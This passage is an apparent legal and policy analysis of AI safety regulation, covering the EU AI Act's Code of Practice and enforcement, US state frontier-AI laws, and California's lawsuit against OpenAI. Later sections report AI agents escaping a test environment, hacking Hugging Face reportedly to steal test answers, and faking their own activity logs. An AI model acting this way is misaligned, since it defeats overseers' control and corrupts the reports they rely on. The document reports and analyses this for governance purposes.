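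A presumption also protects a company only against claims under the law that creates it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued a stone supplier after a mineral in the stone beneath a Dublin building caused cracks. The Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it could interpret them, but that the Irish courts did not have to apply the standard's presumption of fitness when deciding the contract claim. By the same reasoning, a hospital might win damages from a developer even if the developer had a complete defence against the AI Office.

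No harmonised standard exists yet for systemic-risk models, and none seems close. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards without undue delay for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but not for the obligations in Article 55.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. An earlier count was 26, so some of the first signatories are no longer on the list.

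xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly lets providers of less risky models sign only the first two chapters, but it doesn't mention the choice that xAI made. The Commission accepted it all the same.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had signed the pledges at Seoul and the White House, which suggests that it expected the Code to constrain it more, although it may have objected mainly to particular measures. The best-known Chinese developers have not signed the Code either.

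A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that signs. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

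A non-signatory might explain, for example, that it has no separate risk assurance team because an outside auditor does the same work, and that could be an adequate answer. But even a company that rejects the Code must apparently study it closely enough to explain how its own practices differ, which gives the Code some influence over developers that never agreed to it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

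The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can obtain documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

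The AI Office prefers to begin with private discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues put developers in regular contact with a supervisor that can impose large fines. Parrillo found that American banks in a similar situation follow guidance they could legally reject, so developers may follow the Code more closely in Europe than its legal status would suggest.

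The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients.

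The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers are legally required to answer them. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which it can fine the company for not replying.

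In September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He added that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was true of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but the duties on high-risk systems did not yet apply.

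OpenAI and Anthropic are the first companies publicly linked to the requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, describes questions about an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen described the subjects of these requests in much the same terms as in August, so these may be the same requests.

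Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to a model still in testing. The Commission could reply that the article expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that a company already selling similar models had to manage the risks of testing them. If the company's argument succeeded, the Act would do little to constrain a dangerous model until its developer decided to release it.

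By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently announced no breach findings or fines against any provider of general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for such a case, but the AI Office may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the planned resources inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

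The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the power to make a company's commitments binding. This power applies to AI systems that a company builds on its own models, such as a chatbot. If the company offers commitments during an investigation, the AI Office can make them binding by a formal decision and close the case. A company that breaks them can be fined and can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The original Act has a similar procedure for commitments to reduce systemic risks from models.

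Once the AI Office had made a company's promise binding, the company could no longer rewrite it alone, the way Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Suppose a chatbot developer had made a binding promise to test each update for hacking ability. Skipping one test to keep up with a rival would be a punishable breach, and the AI Office would have five years to act on it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

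### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models but delayed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to apply.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some uses in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
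| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The EU's main official reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that technical standards and guidance were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to apply the rules. Companies would have had to meet general requirements without knowing what would satisfy them. Because the EU postponed binding law partly to wait for voluntary standards and guidance, the people who write standards have some practical influence over when a law takes effect, though they cannot change it.

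A company that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company with a hiring tool almost ready for sale therefore has a reason to release it by late 2027.

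The Omnibus also weakened the wording of one duty. The Act had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The duty is still binding, but it will be much harder to accuse a company of a breach if it offers its staff a short course.

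### EU soft law in court

*Grimaldi* (C-322/88), a 1989 Court of Justice judgment, is the leading case on the legal weight of non-binding EU texts. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on two Commission recommendations, which urged countries to adopt a European list and to compensate workers who could prove that their work had caused an unlisted disease.

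The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave Grimaldi no rights he could enforce in a national court. But national judges had to take them into consideration when deciding cases, especially if the recommendations helped to interpret national measures that implemented them or were meant to supplement binding EU law. A judge would therefore make a legal error by ignoring a relevant recommendation, but not by considering it and finding it unpersuasive. The American *Skidmore* doctrine similarly leaves the final interpretation to the judge, but offers more guidance on what makes an agency's view persuasive.

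*Grimaldi* would probably affect a damages claim against an AI developer. A judge could decline to apply the case directly, because independent experts wrote the Code of Practice and so it is not formally a recommendation. The reasoning in *Grimaldi* still fits the Code quite well, since the Code exists to supplement Article 55, and both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. The hospital in the earlier example could reasonably ask a national court to consider whether the developer had departed from the Code.

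Companies may also want to challenge a guideline that they think misreads the law. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19), decided in 2021, the French banks' federation objected to European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and sell products for consumers. The French regulator had announced that it would comply with the guidelines, and the federation challenged that announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that nobody could ask it directly to annul the guidelines, because they had no binding effect, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. The Court then examined the guidelines and found that the authority had acted within its powers.

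This indirect route would be less convenient for a developer of general-purpose models. The Commission itself enforces the duties on these developers, so there will often be no decision by a national regulator to challenge. The developer would more likely have to wait until the Commission fined it, then ask the EU's judges to reject the interpretation behind the fine. Many companies would rather follow a doubtful guideline than risk a fine.

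### The British duty to have regard

British statutes often require public bodies to "have regard" to official guidance. A public body can meet this duty without following the guidance, but it cannot disregard the guidance simply because it prefers another policy.

The leading case is *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005. A patient at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital, challenged its rules on seclusion, which means confining a patient alone to protect others. A government code issued under the Mental Health Act called for a doctor to review each seclusion every four hours. Ashworth's policy provided for much less frequent medical reviews once a patient had been secluded for some time.

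The judges held by three to two that the policy was lawful. Lord Bingham accepted that the code was guidance and not an instruction, but held that a hospital should depart from it only for "cogent reasons", which a court would examine carefully. He found that Ashworth had such reasons. The code was written for psychiatric hospitals in general, where seclusion was usually short, while Ashworth held unusually dangerous patients and sometimes had to seclude them for many days. Its managers had considered the code and explained why they needed a different policy. Lord Steyn, in dissent, thought that the decision reduced legal protection for mentally ill patients. In 2007, Parliament added an express duty to have regard to the code.

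Departing from guidance is harder under *Munjaz* than under *Grimaldi*. Suppose a statute required public bodies to have regard to a code on buying AI systems, and the code advised them to have a person review every automated refusal of a benefit. A council that reviewed only a sample would need to show that it had read the advice and had a good reason for departing from it, such as evidence that sampling caught as many errors. It could not rely on cost alone if the code's drafters had already considered cost. Under *Grimaldi*, the judge must consider the code, but the council has no separate duty to justify departing from it.

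The gap analysis that the Commission expects from companies outside the Code of Practice is closer to *Munjaz*, since the company must explain its alternative. But the British duty normally applies to public bodies and depends on a statute or a similar legal basis. Much official guidance has no such basis, including much of what the British government told the public during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

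The weight of guidance in Britain also depends on its quality. In *R (Ali) v Newham* (2012), about a London council's policy on textured paving for blind pedestrians, the High Court considered guidance that no statute required the council to follow. The judge looked at who had written it, how thorough their work was, and how well they had weighed the interests of the people affected. The same factors would affect the weight of guidance on testing AI models, so a document written quickly after an incident might carry little weight.

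Parliament can also give a code much more force against private companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 treats an online platform as complying with a duty if it adopts the measures recommended for that duty in a code from Ofcom, the communications regulator. This gives platforms more protection than a rebuttable presumption would, and much more than the EU's Code of Practice does. A platform may take other measures, but it must then record what they are and how they meet the duty.

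## US state laws that give force to voluntary documents

Several US states give legal effect to documents written by AI companies and standards bodies, much as Britain's Online Safety Act does for Ofcom's codes. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In Texas, following NIST's AI framework is voluntary, but a company that does so may have a defence if the state sues it.

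### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework.

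A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" create a legal duty to follow it. Without that duty, a company could publish a demanding policy and then ignore it, as long as it did not lie about doing so.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack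 or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The law does not require low thresholds or strong safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company that makes little use of outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

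A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause, since it published its reasons. Because of the 30-day window, a developer could argue that a new version governed its conduct before it was published. The Attorney General could answer that the duty is to follow a published framework.

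SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about its models would break the law without facing this penalty.

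The Attorney General will often need an insider to reveal a breach, because much of what a framework covers happens inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the state. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but according to the committee, legislators removed that protection and several other provisions, including mandatory independent audits, to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

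### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million and $30 million, by at least 90%. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover a Californian company with no laboratory there.

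Illinois passed its law in July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
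|---|---|---|---|
| When does the framework duty start? | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit? | No | No | Yes |

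The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. According to the same summary, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in Illinois, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's most important difference from California is that its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. Companies write their own frameworks in all three states, but in New York the department could specify what an adequate framework contains. Such a rule could bind companies, unlike the department's advice.

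Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. But for now, only California's law has a framework duty in force.

### Protection for following a named document

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI intended to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework.

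To use the defence, a company that follows NIST's advice must therefore also have discovered the violation. A company that discovers a violation through testing or from a complaint can use the same defence without showing that it followed any framework. The Texas law thus gives companies only a fairly modest reason to adopt NIST's advice.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave the NIST framework a larger role. As enacted, it offered a defence to a company that could prove it had discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with either the framework, an international standard on managing AI, or an equivalent. But the legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026 before any company could use the defence, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how a safe harbour can work than as a statement of current Colorado law.

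Both states referred to the latest version of NIST's documents. This keeps the defence up to date, but it also lets NIST change what a company must do to qualify for it without a vote in either legislature. The cuts the White House has asked NIST to make could therefore alter a defence in a state lawsuit.

SB 53 has its own safe harbour for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. It counts as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that document's standards, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't.

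If NIST and the two security agencies published a stricter version of their advice on notifying the government about incidents, and California designated it, the advice would still bind nobody under federal law. But a developer that chose to rely on it would have a state-law duty to follow it until withdrawing its declaration. New York's new office will have a similar power to approve federal guidance, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

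A bill text from the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as complying with one of the bill's duties if the developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The EU's code gives signatories no presumption of conformity in Europe, so under this text, signing it would have given them more legal protection in Illinois than in Europe.

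### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its risk levels and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this rating as a precaution. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. On one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

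The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped a different set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that a High rating for cybersecurity triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

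OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for it.

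Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it.

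The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December the office had apparently announced no finding on the dispute. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

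### Whose reading should prevail

SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting a framework, so a court would have to choose one. The court could give special weight to the company's reading, ask what an informed outsider would have understood, or resolve any doubt against the company, as courts often do with the party that drafted an ambiguous contract.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own reading. Its staff wrote the framework and know what each safeguard is for. The reading also makes technical sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to carry out a harmful plan. A court may also hesitate to penalise a company that could not have known it was breaking a rule.

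But a framework is a public document, and outsiders cannot check a company's conduct against an intention it never published. If the company's reading always prevailed, it could change its framework by reinterpreting it, without having to publish and justify a material change. Even federal agencies do not get that much deference. Under *Kisor*, a court would give little weight to an interpretation that an agency first offered when defending its own conduct.

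The fairest test therefore seems to be what an informed outsider would have understood, and some evidence of that predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the consequences of a High rating for cybersecurity. According to the post, these "probably" include safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. This supports the Midas Project, since a careful reader had connected cyber risk to those safeguards ten months earlier without mentioning autonomy as a condition. But "probably" also supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear. And if the safeguards were only for large-scale internal use, the release alone would not have triggered them.

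Even if OpenAI lost the argument about wording, it could avoid part of the penalty. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, so it would probably excuse the company's public claim to have followed the framework if that claim rested on an honest and reasonable mistake about the framework. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply, so the same mistake would not be a complete defence to breaking the framework, though it could reduce the penalty because the amount depends on severity.

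Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, that might not be enough, because the model might have had long-range autonomy. The system card describes its performance as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", although it could have improved without reaching the relevant level. In OpenAI's favour, an outside security firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI seems to have applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but as lacking autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it.

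The Attorney General might also have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had to follow. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Anthropic similarly keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. If a company's statutory framework is separate and less demanding, breaking the better-known policy may not violate the duty to comply, although misleading people about that policy could still be a violation. OpenAI does not seem to have used this defence in February.

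The dispute resurfaced in July, after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Johnston said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The models' behaviour does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because one of the two was newer and the other unreleased. But they reportedly operated for days, which makes it hard for OpenAI to use the same argument again.

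### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to running a particular hacking test two weeks before every release, while another commits to "appropriate testing". If both release a model after a rushed afternoon of checks, the Attorney General has a much easier case against the first, even though its policy is better.

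The following entries are invented, but a lawyer could draft either version for a framework under SB 53.

| Subject | Hard to breach | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | We consider whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. | A model crosses the threshold if it completes eight of these ten hacking exercises without help. |
| Outside assessors | We involve third parties where appropriate. | An outside evaluator has two weeks with every new model before release. |
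| Internal use | We monitor internal use in proportion to the risk. | No agent may run unattended until the security team has tested its monitoring. |

OpenAI's policy has been open to this criticism since before SB 53 took effect. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model rated High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which leaves room for judgement. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, a legal duty to follow the framework does not guarantee any mitigation either.

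The framework's wording also mattered after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at the highest level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached that level. But one version of the threshold refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold.

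Defenders of the approach can reply that SB 53 limits how vague a company's framework can be. The framework must cover all ten subjects, and the Attorney General could argue that a few empty sentences do not describe how a company approaches them. A company that materially weakens a precise policy must publish a justification. A company with a vague framework also risks a separate violation, for making misleading statements, if it tells the public that its safeguards are strict. These limits would rule out a framework with almost no content, but probably not a long one carefully worded to avoid commitments.

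Outside audits may also push companies to define their terms, because an Illinois auditor will have to know what a phrase such as "where appropriate" requires before certifying that a company did it. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. An auditor could report that a company kept a weak promise but could not demand a stronger one. New York's rulemaking power is more promising, if the department uses it to set minimum contents for the companies' documents.

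Another, more basic defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. On this view, legislators do not yet know which safeguards to require and can learn by comparing what companies try. This is a good reason to let frameworks differ, but not to accept vague ones, because nobody can learn much from a company that does not specify what it did. Ziosi and her co-authors treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make.

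The objection about vagueness is therefore mostly right about California's current law. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring each framework to name a test, the result that triggers action and the person who decides. The company would still choose the test and the safeguards, but it could no longer protect itself by leaving the promise undefined.

### How much a violation costs

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty would equal roughly 13 minutes of its revenue. The original $10 million limit would have equalled a little over two hours. EU fines, by contrast, can grow with a company's worldwide turnover.

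SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company used a model for 90 days without a safeguard that its framework required, the Attorney General might count this as one violation or 90. Even 90 violations at the maximum penalty would total $90 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter.

The sanction, one of the factors Parrillo identified, is low, so most of the deterrence has to come from the other consequences of a lawsuit. A lawsuit could force a company to hand over internal documents, and a finding that it had broken its own safety policy could worry customers and investors. These consequences depend on the state being willing to sue, so a company that expects no lawsuit has little financial reason to delay a valuable release.

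### OpenAI's request to extend the law

The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in SB 53. According to Mission Local, a state official told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Most of the law's categories of serious incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The gap was partly a choice, since the committee's analysis shows that late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm.

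One category of reportable incident requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Arguably, a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer, but the state did not treat the incident as reportable.

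On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

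SB 53 already partly covers unreleased models, because a framework must address internal use and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use. The proposal would have added a duty to watch for dangerous behaviour before a disaster. But OpenAI's narrow definition would cover the Hugging Face hack and not a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring without touching another organisation's data.

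OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, and Calvin found its later account of that support "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. A more cynical interpretation, which The Next Web attributes to the journalist Pranav Dixit, is that OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and also take credit for restraint.

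The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, apparently too late for legislators to act on it. Mission Local's account in September mentions no amendment, and in November Ziosi and her co-authors still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve. SB 53's annual review may not close the gap, because the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of a serious incident.

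## How general law reaches safety promises

A safety promise can have legal consequences even if no AI statute covers it. California did not treat the Hugging Face hack as reportable under SB 53, but in November 2026 its Attorney General sued OpenAI over it under a consumer protection law and a public nuisance rule, both much older than the company. Besides deception law, people can try to enforce safety promises through contract, negligence and the rules on what companies tell investors. They have to prove different things under each.

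### Specific claims, vague praise and promises about the future

Deception law penalises businesses for materially misleading statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal version, and the states have their own. The FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

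Specific claims that evidence can disprove are the easiest to challenge. If a company says that an outside evaluator tests every model before release, one untested release disproves it. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is much safer for the company because reasonable people do not treat it as fact. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court might well call that puffery. It would be less likely to apply that label to an advertisement, quoted by PPC Land, that told parents "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, because an expert could check whether they were always on.

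A company's promise about the future is deceptive if, when making it, the company did not mean to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. If a company that signed the 2026 White House accord never planned to hire an independent auditor, its signature would have misled the public from the start. The case would be much weaker if the company did plan to hire one but dropped the idea a year later to save money. Investigators therefore need budgets and emails from the time of the promise.

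The FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, is a good model because the company also rewrote its policy. Gateway promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, the company began renting the information to marketers in 2003, including details of customers' children, and only later changed the policy to allow it. The FTC mainly alleged that Gateway had acted deceptively, because its original statement had become false, and unfairly, because it had applied the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004 without a court ruling. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply such changes to old data without customers' consent.

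The first allegation applies easily to a safety policy, because a developer that breaks its published policy while still displaying it is doing much the same thing as Gateway. The second is harder to apply, because Gateway already held its customers' data, whereas a developer that openly drops a promise about future models has usually taken nothing from people in exchange for it. To make the second allegation against Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause, a critic would probably need to find customers who had paid in advance because of that commitment.

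Companies may also object that a safety policy is not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) about press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, so the state's laws on misleading advertising could apply, even though Nike was describing its own conduct and taking part in a public debate. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

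### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which detected the attack and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible. In an August letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote, based on public reporting, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own test.

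California announced an investigation in September. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tested such models. The table compares the state's account, which no court has yet examined, with arguments that OpenAI could make but has not made publicly.

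| Subject | What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges really happened | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Staff kept tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | The monitoring existed but failed |
| Test environment | It was secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI went on testing despite evidence of this | OpenAI reasonably believed it was secure |
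| Safeguards | OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed some protections during tests | A test of hacking ability is useless if the model refuses to hack |

The allegation about oversight looks the strongest, if OpenAI's own words were as definite as the state's paraphrase. Calling oversight "constant" is a factual claim that would be hard to reconcile with weeks of missed signs. "Appropriate" and "robust" are more open to argument. OpenAI could also argue that the statements were not material, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker tests unreleased models. That argument is stronger when applied to ordinary users than to businesses that connect OpenAI's agents to their own systems.

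The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, names the Preparedness Framework as one of them and says it called for continuous, robust monitoring. Breaking an internal policy supports a deception claim only if OpenAI had led people to believe that it was following the policy.

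### The statutes in the complaint

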